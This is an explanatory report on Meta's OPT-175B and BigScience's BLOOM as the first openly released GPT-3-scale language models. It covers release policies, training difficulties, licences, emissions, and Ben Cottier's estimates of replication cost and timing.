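# OPT-175B and BLOOM: the first open releases of GPT-3-scale language models and their value as precedents

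## GPT-3 without its weights, May 2020 to April 2022

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model. Such a model is a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release its weights. Outsiders could not obtain a model of the same size until May 2022, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B. In July 2022 an international research collaboration, BigScience, let anyone download its model BLOOM. The two releases are precedents in the debate over whether developers of powerful AI should publish their models. Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities used them to estimate how quickly GPT-3's capabilities spread.

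### What GPT-3 consists of

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers in the calculation that turn input into output are the weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one in which every weight takes part in processing every token). They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and the English Wikipedia.

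Researchers measure the size of such a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The usual rule of thumb comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight ought to change takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per weight per token, and for GPT-3:

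6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens = 3.15E+23 FLOP

The notation means 3.15 times ten to the power of 23 operations, which would take ten years on a machine that performed a quadrillion every second. Brown and colleagues' table has 3.14E+23 because it starts from a slightly lower count of 174.6 billion weights. Both figures leave out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

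Kaplan and colleagues also gave companies a reason to spend so much. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its training compute grow. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%. This gain is small but predictable, so a company could pay for a much larger model with a fair idea of how well it would predict text. OpenAI published this finding four months before GPT-3, so its competitors could read it too.

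When first announced, GPT-3 was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. To get an answer, users wrote text that the answer would naturally continue, often starting with a few solved examples. Brown and colleagues reported that on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with examples, without any change to its weights. It also wrote short news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones.

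### Interface or weights

Most people who used GPT-3 never had a copy of it. Their software sent text to OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers returned a continuation. Using a model through a channel that its developer controls is called structured access. The API that OpenAI (2020) announced accepted almost any English prompt, and customers could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI could monitor and limit use, upgrade the models behind the interface, and cut a customer off.

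Without anyone's permission, a person who holds a model's weights can copy them, run them unmonitored on their own machines, fine-tune them for any purpose (including removing safeguards) and study the model's internal workings. In a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that published weights had helped academics study models' internals and had let people adapt models to their own needs. To argue for keeping its best models behind an interface, it cited a case in which it and Microsoft detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. Hackers running the weights on their own hardware would not have needed OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could not have cut off their access. OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it sells access to its models. Its technical point is still correct, since a developer can close an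 account but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

Developers have more than these two options. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative models of 2018 to 2022 into six groups by how their developers first released them.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some selected outputs | Gopher (DeepMind) |
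| Staged | Larger and larger versions over a set period | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| API | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A developer can also limit access to a model to applicants it approves. When those applicants receive the weights themselves, this is called a gated release. Solaiman considered such restrictions unreliable because researchers share files and log-ins with colleagues without the developer's knowledge, though she still counted them as a real obstacle. She also pointed out that permission to download a very large model is of little use without the hardware to run it.

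People often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the data and code are public. For scientific work, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also lists as requirements the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Open source is a stricter standard. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model released with only its weights does not qualify, and neither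 does one whose licence forbids certain uses. Some critics want a stricter definition, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that accepting a description in place of missing data remains contested.

### From GPT-2 to the API

OpenAI first withheld a language model's weights in February 2019, with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code, but it released a much smaller version with 124 million weights. In May it described its plan as a staged release, in which it would publish the models one size at a time and look for harm between releases. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May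 and August, and the full model on November 5, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2, and by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. When it released the final version, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. It is hard to judge from this whether the delay was worthwhile, because GPT-2 was a fairly weak model and nobody knows how much harm a faster release would have done.

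OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights instead of releasing them in stages, as it had with GPT-2. It opened an API to selected customers on June 11, 2020, two weeks after the paper came out, and gave three reasons for not publishing the model. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides bigger companies could benefit from the underlying technology, whereas an API would make it available to small ones. The third was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because the company could widen or narrow access as it learned how people used the model. The second reason is partly a factual claim about costs, which the releases of 2022 made it possible to check.

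OpenAI reviewed every app built on GPT-3 before it went live and said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and similar uses. By September 2020, a separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and room for very few, and OpenAI gave priority to those who wanted to study fairness and representation.

### The models that followed

Other companies soon built models of this class and also withheld the weights. DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, by December 2020 and published its paper a year later. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, launched Jurassic-1-Jumbo that August through an API with a free tier. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion weights, in April 2022. Cottier set the threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model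 at 1E+23 FLOP of training compute, about a third of the amount used for GPT-3, and counted nine such models between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, none of which had widely accessible weights.

Announcement dates can understate how fast capabilities spread. The next model of GPT-3's class to be announced was HyperCLOVA, a year after GPT-3. But a rival laboratory had trained Gopher within about seven months of GPT-3's paper and had not announced it.

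None of the nine was an exact copy of GPT-3. Gopher and PaLM were much larger, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo used a different tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's architecture and main training settings, so the developers did not have to work out the method from scratch. A variation also made for a more impressive paper or a more useful product than a duplicate would have. The developers had different reasons for withholding the weights. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind wanted to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further work on alignment. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said ethical concerns were the main reason at Google and thought her managers were sincere about them. AI21 Labs earned its revenue by selling access to its models, so giving them away would have undercut its business.

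The pattern extended beyond these few companies. In Solaiman's plot of language models by size and form of release, most models with fewer than six billion weights were towards the open end, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

### EleutherAI's attempt at a copy

EleutherAI, a decentralised collective of mostly part-time contributors, set out to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. With no funding, it assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text, part of which Meta later used to train OPT-175B. Google gave the group free time on its chips through a research scheme, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cloud start-up, then supplied processors free of charge because it wanted someone to test its hardware. EleutherAI began work on its training code in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022,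 with its weights, code and data. The model had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. EleutherAI based its training settings on those in the GPT-3 paper because it lacked the resources to search for its own.

There are two accounts of why the group stopped there. One is that CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Sid Black, a lead contributor, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected that this was too high, since the team never got to attempt a full-size run and would probably have met unforeseen problems. The other account is from a former participant, who reported that many members did not want to speed up a race in AI development.

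Lack of hardware and reluctance may well both have stopped EleutherAI, a volunteer group whose members wanted different things. The more hardware mattered, the stronger the group's failure is as evidence of how high the compute barrier was in 2021. The hardware explanation looks better supported, because the group moved from one donor of computing time to another in search of more. But a group with doubts about its goal may also search less hard for computing time, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish that from a real shortage.

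### The researchers' complaint

In April 2022, researchers who wanted to study a large dense language model could download one with 20 billion weights, but none close to the size of GPT-3. Meta had published dense models with up to 13 billion weights and a sparse one with 1.1 trillion, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In *OPT*, the paper that introduced Meta's model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that "only a few highly resourced labs" had full access to large language models. They argued that this had limited researchers' ability to study how and why such models work, and had slowed progress on known problems such as bias and toxic output.

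The complaint is fair, though it does not apply to all research. An API is good enough for many experiments on how a model responds to a prompt, but not for studying the model's internals. It is also a poor basis for results that others must be able to repeat, since OpenAI told customers in 2020 that it was constantly upgrading the technology. According to Solaiman, people even had to use EleutherAI's testing software to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind the API.

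Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they compared OPT-175B with GPT-3. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores on MultiRC, a reading test, through the API, and suspected that the two teams had run the test differently. GPT-3 also did considerably worse than OPT-175B on a hate-speech test. They thought the API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, or that the unmoderated social media posts in OPT-175B's training data might have helped it. They could not test the original model to find out because they did not have its weights.

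## Two releases in 2022: OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta announced OPT-175B on May 3, 2022, and BigScience released BLOOM on July 12. Both are base models of almost exactly GPT-3's size. A single team at Meta built OPT-175B, while more than a thousand people worked on BLOOM over a year. The figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues and from BigScience's paper, *BLOOM* (2022).

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
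|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Training text | About 180 billion tokens, mostly English | About 341 billion tokens in 46 natural and 13 programming languages |
| Processors | 992 Nvidia A100s | 384 Nvidia A100s |
| Length of the run | About two months | About three and a half months |
| Who could get the weights | Applicants whom Meta approved | Anyone who accepted the licence |
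| Main limit on use | No commercial use | 13 restrictions on particular uses |

### Training OPT-175B

Meta wanted researchers to have a model comparable to GPT-3, so Zhang and colleagues largely copied the architecture and training settings in OpenAI's paper. They took their text from three existing collections: books and news stories of the kind used to train the earlier model RoBERTa, parts of EleutherAI's Pile, and Reddit discussions. They kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut that source by about two thirds. They left out some parts of the Pile because these made training less stable in trials with a model of 1.3 billion weights. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the model went through much of its 180-billion-token corpus more than once.

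Such a run spreads one calculation over all the processors, and a single faulty machine can halt it. In two months the team restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times and cycled more than 100 machines out of the cluster. It estimated that the software had automatically restarted the run at least 70 more times. At each manual restart, engineers ran diagnostic tests, removed suspect machines and went back to the last checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to *opt 175b*, a page of technical notes, the run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. At the speed Meta reported, the calculations alone would have taken about 33 days, so the run was active only 52% to 59% of the time.

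The model's loss also diverged several times, meaning that its predictions suddenly got worse instead of better. The team would return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Part of the problem was probably the number format. Meta stored the weights in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold very large or very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to keep the results in range. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences tended to coincide with this factor crashing to zero, and they restarted from checkpoints where it was still high enough. Among other improvised fixes, they switched to a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

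Meta published all this in a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call. Papers on large models usually leave such details out. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because developers cannot test each change they make in the middle of a run without spending far more on computing. The omission makes it harder to judge how difficult GPT-3 was to copy, because a paper that gives only the final settings makes the work look like a matter of buying enough processors. The log also records the staff time needed to keep the run going. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists an earlier public training log, BigScience's record of its 2021 experiments. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, uses Meta's log to show students how training at this scale differs from training a toy model.

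### What Meta found when it tested the model

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, the scores of both model families varied unpredictably with model size, probably because the tests were small (one had only 56 questions). With solved examples in the prompt, the comparison was less clear. The paper's text describes the two families as similar on average, but a caption describes OPT as lagging behind. These comparisons assume that Meta ran the tests as OpenAI did, which Meta could not fully check.

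OPT-175B produced more toxic text than both GPT-3 and Google's PaLM in a test that scored 25 continuations of each of 10,000 sentence openings. The gap may well come from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training text. OPT-175B also showed more bias than GPT-3 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, scoring 69.5 against GPT-3's 67.2. The two scored about the same on another stereotype test.

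The model was also awkward to use. When given a direct instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out, and it easily got stuck repeating itself. OpenAI had already published a method for training models to follow instructions, but Zhang and colleagues did not apply it. Because they wanted to match GPT-3, they also left out known methods for reducing toxicity. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". So in May 2022 Meta offered researchers a rough equivalent of OpenAI's 2020 model.

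### Meta's gate

Anyone could download the smaller OPT models. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) listed seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with a 66-billion version to follow. People had to apply for the full model, which Meta said it would make available to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. Meta said it was sharing the weights so that outsiders could study the risks of such models without using the energy needed to train their own.

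All sizes of OPT came under the same non-commercial licence. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, the licence also forbids military, nuclear and surveillance uses, and its restrictions cover the model's output as well as the model itself. According to *GPT-Free*, a news summary of the release, Meta did not offer the full model to military researchers or to those working with biometric or surveillance data.

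By July 26, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. These totals do not give an acceptance rate, because the requests came from individuals as well as institutions and Meta was still working through them. Staff checked every request by hand before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an institutional email address and described their plans in detail. This favoured established researchers. An independent programmer with a good idea but no publications would have had to wait, and might never have received access.

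The access gate gave Meta a list of everyone with an authorised copy. Meta could not control what happened to the file afterwards, and a copy could leak from any of the 668 recipients.

### BigScience and its training text

BigScience began in May 2021 as a year-long research workshop. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, helped fund it, and the French government granted it computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Participants were volunteers or had their employers' agreement to take part. *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (Hugging Face, 2022) reports that there were over 1,000 of them, from more than 70 countries.

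The collaboration put much of its effort into the training text, a corpus of 498 datasets called ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that people chose and documented the sources for 62% of the text. Participants found many of these sources at events run with local groups such as Masakhane, a community for research on African languages. BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and widened the list on the advice of language communities. Any three people fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select sources and guide the processing.

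The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. BigScience included it partly because the chosen sources did not hold enough text for a model of this size, and partly because other models had relied on such pages and leaving them out would have made comparisons harder. Native speakers set the filters for each language, aiming to remove spam and machine-generated text without judging what people had written. BigScience took this care because a list of banned words meant to remove pornography from an earlier corpus had also removed text by and about gay and transgender people. For privacy, BigScience ran software over the web pages to delete email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Because of a bug, the computer code from GitHub included only files under one family of open-source licences.

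The 46 languages have very unequal shares of the corpus. English makes up 30%, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has about 170 kilobytes, less text than a typical novel.

BigScience also tried to work out who should control such a collection. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed an international body in which the people who wrote the text or hold rights to it would share in decisions about its use. BigScience could not set up this body in time. Instead, it asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper Le Monde, and kept the sources separate so that it could respect the terms of each.

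These commitments limited how much of the data BigScience could publish. Solaiman classed BLOOM as fully open, but BigScience judged that it could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with providers. Researchers who want the whole corpus must apply for it. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a partial remedy, a search engine that lets anyone look up passages in the corpus without receiving a copy.

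### Training and testing BLOOM

BLOOM's final training run lasted 117 days and went more smoothly than Meta's. BigScience had already made its worst mistakes on a trial model with 104 billion weights, whose training failed on older processors and could not be recovered. The engineers suspected the float16 format that Meta also used, so they switched to bfloat16 for BLOOM. It takes up the same space but covers a much wider range of values, with less precision. They also added a layer to steady training, although their own tests showed that it made the model slightly worse at unfamiliar tasks. The loss spiked only once, and the model soon recovered. One or two processors failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically.

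During BLOOM's training, DeepMind researchers published evidence that models of this size needed more text than developers had been using. BigScience responded by training on another 25 billion tokens of text the model had already seen, for a total of 366 billion. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.9E+23 FLOP, somewhat more than for GPT-3.

BigScience's tests gave mixed results:

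- **English tasks.** BLOOM was generally behind OPT-175B when the prompt had no examples, and level or ahead when it had one. On most of these tasks, though, both models averaged close to chance.
- **Translation.** On a scale where 100 would be a perfect match with a reference translation, BLOOM scored 45 from English into French and 37 from Swahili into English. From Yoruba into English it scored 4, and from Swahili into Yoruba 1.
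- **Summaries.** It did better than OPT-175B at summarising text in several languages.
- **Code.** It solved 16% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, against 29% for a much smaller OpenAI model that had received extra training on code.

The Yoruba scores show that putting a language on the list did not ensure that BLOOM could use it. BigScience's early reporting was also careless in places. According to BLOOM's model card, a public description of the model and its limits, BigScience's *bloom* page once held further results that were wrong and that the evaluation group had not approved.

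### The Responsible AI License

BigScience released BLOOM's code under an ordinary open-source licence and its weights under a new Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Any person or institution could download and build on the model for free if they followed 13 restrictions on its use. The restrictions also apply to fine-tuned versions and to models trained on BLOOM's output. BigScience based them on its ethical charter and the model card, which lists spam, disinformation, harassment, impersonation and surveillance without consent as misuse.

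Because of these restrictions, BLOOM's weights are not open source in the strict sense. BigScience chose this deliberately to balance unrestricted access with responsible use. Under a licence with no restrictions, it would have had no grounds to object to even the worst uses. But restrictions can also deter legitimate users who are unsure whether their work is allowed. For instance, BLOOM's model card lists all biomedical use as out of scope, while some of the researchers who applied for OPT-175B wanted to work with clinical data.

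Enforcing the licence is harder, because BigScience cannot monitor private copies and terms of use are unlikely to deter someone running a disinformation campaign. Companies and universities are more likely to comply, since they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, and the licence gives BigScience a legal basis for complaint if a forbidden use comes to light. It is therefore a reasonable tool against careless or borderline uses by people who can be identified, but it does little to stop determined abuse. Meta's licence had the same weakness, although Meta knew who its recipients were.

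### Carbon estimates

Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted the equivalent of 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with an outside estimate of 500 tonnes for GPT-3. Part of the difference came from more efficient hardware. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated that GPT-3 used about four times as much electricity as OPT-175B, and GPT-3's electricity was also nearly twice as carbon-intensive.

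The comparable figure for BLOOM is 25 tonnes. Its training used more electricity than OPT-175B's (433 megawatt-hours against 324), but the French grid runs largely on nuclear power and emits about a quarter as much carbon per unit of electricity as the grid used for OPT-175B. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later model, assumes the average US grid for every model, which gives about 137 tonnes for OPT-175B and about 183 for BLOOM. BLOOM's lower original figure therefore reflects where BigScience trained it rather than a more efficient run.

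The totals also depend on what the researchers count. The 25 tonnes cover only the electricity the processors used during training. Luccioni and colleagues added 15 tonnes for keeping the machines and the building running and 11 for manufacturing the equipment, for a total of 50.5. BigScience's own paper had earlier reported 81 tonnes, mainly because it used a much higher figure for idle equipment. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes, using a general model with different assumptions about BLOOM's location and power supply. None of these larger totals can be compared directly with OPT-175B's 75 tonnes, which exclude manufacturing and the data centre's overheads.

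Trial runs add a great deal to a model's emissions. BLOOM's final run caused only 37% of the emissions from the electricity that BigScience's computing used, and Zhang and colleagues thought that experiments and downtime roughly doubled their figure for OPT-175B. This supports Meta's argument that sharing weights saves energy, but only if recipients would otherwise have trained their own models, and few of the 668 approved applicants could have afforded to.

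### Research that needed the weights

Applicants for access to OPT-175B proposed work on protein design, quantum physics, mathematical proofs, content moderation and translation between languages with little written text. Meta's list of these proposals doesn't show what the applicants achieved, and they could have done some of the work through an API. Work on BLOOM includes clear examples of research that requires the weights.

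One is a study, in BigScience's paper, of how BLOOM represents grammar. The researchers fed the model sentences in 17 languages, recorded the network's internal values at each layer and trained simple classifiers to read grammatical features from them, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. An API that returns only text does not reveal those values. Surprisingly, the classifiers did at least as well with a BLOOM model of 1.7 billion weights as with the full one.

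BigScience also fine-tuned BLOOM on 83 datasets of tasks written out as instructions, in 46 languages. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, was much better than BLOOM at tasks it had not been trained on, including some where BLOOM had done little better than guessing. OpenAI also let its customers fine-tune GPT-3, but only on OpenAI's servers and under its terms of use.

Luccioni and colleagues used BLOOM's weights to measure the energy needed to keep such a model available. They ran it on 16 processors for about 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about four watt-hours per request. Roughly three quarters of that energy went to keeping the model in memory. Someone who runs a private copy and rarely uses it would therefore pay mostly for idle machines.

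## What a copy of GPT-3 cost and who could run one: Cottier's study, 2022 to 2023

Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Rethink Priorities published in December 2022, covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of GPT-3-like, and the other two, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-alpha, were clearly weaker. The project took about 500 hours, most of them between April and August 2022. Cottier consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models and the rest on AI governance.

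Cottier gave most of his estimates with a 90% interval. Where he had no systematic way to set one, he chose a range he would be willing to bet on. The intervals therefore describe his own uncertainty, and many of the estimates are informed guesses.

Cottier's main finding on timing was that 23 months passed between GPT-3's publication and Meta's announcement of OPT-175B. He estimated that Meta's project took 78 days and OpenAI's took 92, and Meta finished training four months before the announcement. Most of the 23 months had passed before anyone with enough money set out to copy GPT-3 and share the result.

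### The cost of building

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times as much compute as its final training run (90% interval: two to five times). He based this on intuition and one expert's opinion.

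The final run became about seven times cheaper, mainly because of newer processors. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the A100, which can perform 312 trillion and rented for a similar price. Meta also ran its processors at 47% of their maximum speed, against a reported 21% for GPT-3. Each of Meta's processors therefore performed about 147 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 26 trillion for each of OpenAI's, a 5.6-fold improvement that is enough to explain most of the fall in cost. Cottier cautioned that developers may measure these percentages differently.

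Free software made the work easier too. OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and Jurassic-1-Jumbo were all built with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many processors. Cottier also estimated that publishing a model's training settings saves an imitator about 8% of the total computing cost, with a range of 1% to 20%.

The figure for OPT-175B is easy to check. A run of GPT-3's size takes 3.15E+23 FLOP, and Zhang and colleagues reported speeds of up to 147 trillion operations per second on each of 992 processors:

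3.15E+23 / (992 × 147E+12) = 2.16 million seconds, or about 25 days

That comes to 595,000 processor-hours, so $1.7 million is about $2.90 an hour, close to the price Cottier used elsewhere for renting an A100 on demand from Google.

But 25 days is a minimum. The 33-day estimate for the same calculations fits eight operations per weight per token instead of six, which a run needs if it repeats some calculations to save memory. *LLaMA* assumes 34 days. Including interruptions, the run occupied Meta's cluster for about 62 days, which would cost about $4.3 million at $2.90 per GPU-hour. Cottier's interval for the final run is therefore too narrow if it is meant to cover the time lost to breakdowns, although his $6 million total is large enough to include it.

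He also modelled how far skill can replace money. At full speed and at the on-demand price, GPT-3's training would cost about $0.82 million on A100s. The real budget is then:

$0.82 million × K × D / U

Here K is the project's total compute as a multiple of the final run, D is the share of the on-demand price that the developer pays, and U is the utilisation. An excellent team with its own hardware might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its processors might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would need about $8.6 million. Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 with $2 million, but that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million.

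Cottier treated staff as a minor expense, estimating that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (64% to 98%). *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), on which he was the lead author, gives staff a much larger share, with research and development staff at 29% to 49% of the total cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B and two later models. The later estimate includes company shares as well as salaries, and it spreads the price of hardware over its useful life. Computing is still the largest item, but a sponsor who donated only processors would have left a sizeable part of the cost uncovered.

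### Matching GPT-3 with a smaller model

OPT-175B copied GPT-3's size, but by 2022 there was reason to think that this was wasteful. In March that year DeepMind published a formula for predicting a model's loss from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in its training, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. The limited text therefore added about four times as much loss as the limited model size, so a developer with the same budget could do better by training a smaller model on more text.

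Cottier calculated that the combination of weights and training tokens that matches GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute is 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17, again about 2.00. Training such a model takes 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute. He estimated that the final training run would cost $0.29 million for a developer with its own hardware and $0.96 million for one paying the full cloud price.

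The formula behind Cottier's answer turned out to be faulty. His answer uses 78 tokens per weight, while DeepMind had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on about 20 per weight. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* after recovering 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published graph and refitting the formula. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original researchers confirmed, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version worse.

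With the corrected constants, Cottier's method gives about 41 billion weights, 0.78 trillion tokens and 1.9E+23 FLOP, a saving of about 1.6-fold instead of threefold. The corrected ratio is close to 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this rule holds up well. It barely changed when they recalculated the sizes of DeepMind's models, which differed from the published sizes by up to 15%. The fitting method still involves some guesswork, since *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the usual grid of starting values "entirely heuristic".

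Developers soon brought the cost down in practice. In September 2022 the start-up MosaicML calculated in *GPT-3 quality for 500k* that it could train a model with 30 billion weights on 610 billion tokens for under $500,000. It had measured training speed and cost, but it inferred GPT-3 quality from DeepMind's formula. The corrected formula puts such a model slightly behind GPT-3. In 2023 the company released a model of that size and said in *MPT-30B* that it was better than GPT-3. In VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*, the company's chief executive put the training cost at $700,000.

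Meta's results of February 2023 are better evidence, because they include scores on many tests. *LLaMA* reports that a model with 13 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9%. Its training took 135,168 processor-hours, which would cost about $390,000 at $2.90 an hour. It used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, less than even the faulty formula gave, so better data and changes to the architecture probably helped too. So Cottier's estimate of a threefold saving was not too optimistic about what developers could achieve, although the calculation behind it was wrong.

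### Whether OPT-175B was a replication

Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer had trained the same architecture from scratch and its performance was within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks, a threshold he called somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B only just qualified, with an average accuracy about two percentage points below GPT-3's on 14 tasks. He guessed that BLOOM was also about two points behind, but gave a wider interval of one to ten points. He did not call it a replication, because BigScience had not set out to copy GPT-3 and had used much more multilingual text.

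An average over 14 tasks can hide a large difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues noted that on two of the tasks, both model families did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. Such tasks pull the average gap towards zero. Meta also left two of its 16 tasks out of the average because each seemed to favour one family systematically.

One reader of the study soon objected that people who worked with OPT often found it much worse than GPT-3, and even worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. Another had the same impression from conversations and online discussions. Some of these users may have been comparing OPT with the improved models that OpenAI was selling by 2022, which would have made the gap look larger. Cottier pointed out that Meta's benchmark comparison mostly used GPT-3's original scores from 2020, so OpenAI's later improvements could not explain a gap in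 those results.

Independent tests partly support the objection. HELM, a Stanford project that ran many language models through the same tests from late 2022, placed OPT-175B roughly level with the base version of GPT-3 on overall accuracy and BLOOM somewhat lower. The gap was largest on MMLU, an exam that requires broad knowledge, where both models scored about ten points below GPT-3 and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Meta's 16 tasks had not included such an exam.

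On January 23, 2023, Cottier added a correction saying he now thought OPT-175B "very likely to have significantly worse capability overall" than GPT-3, and he said the same of BLOOM. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that if he were starting again he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He left the rest of the study as it was.

The correction makes 23 months a less reliable measure of how long it took outsiders to get a model as good as GPT-3. Cottier thought GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3, but people had to apply for its weights. The gap is 26 months if measured to GLM-130B and 33 months if measured to LLaMA. The $1.7 million is likewise the cost of a model of GPT-3's size, not of one equally good.

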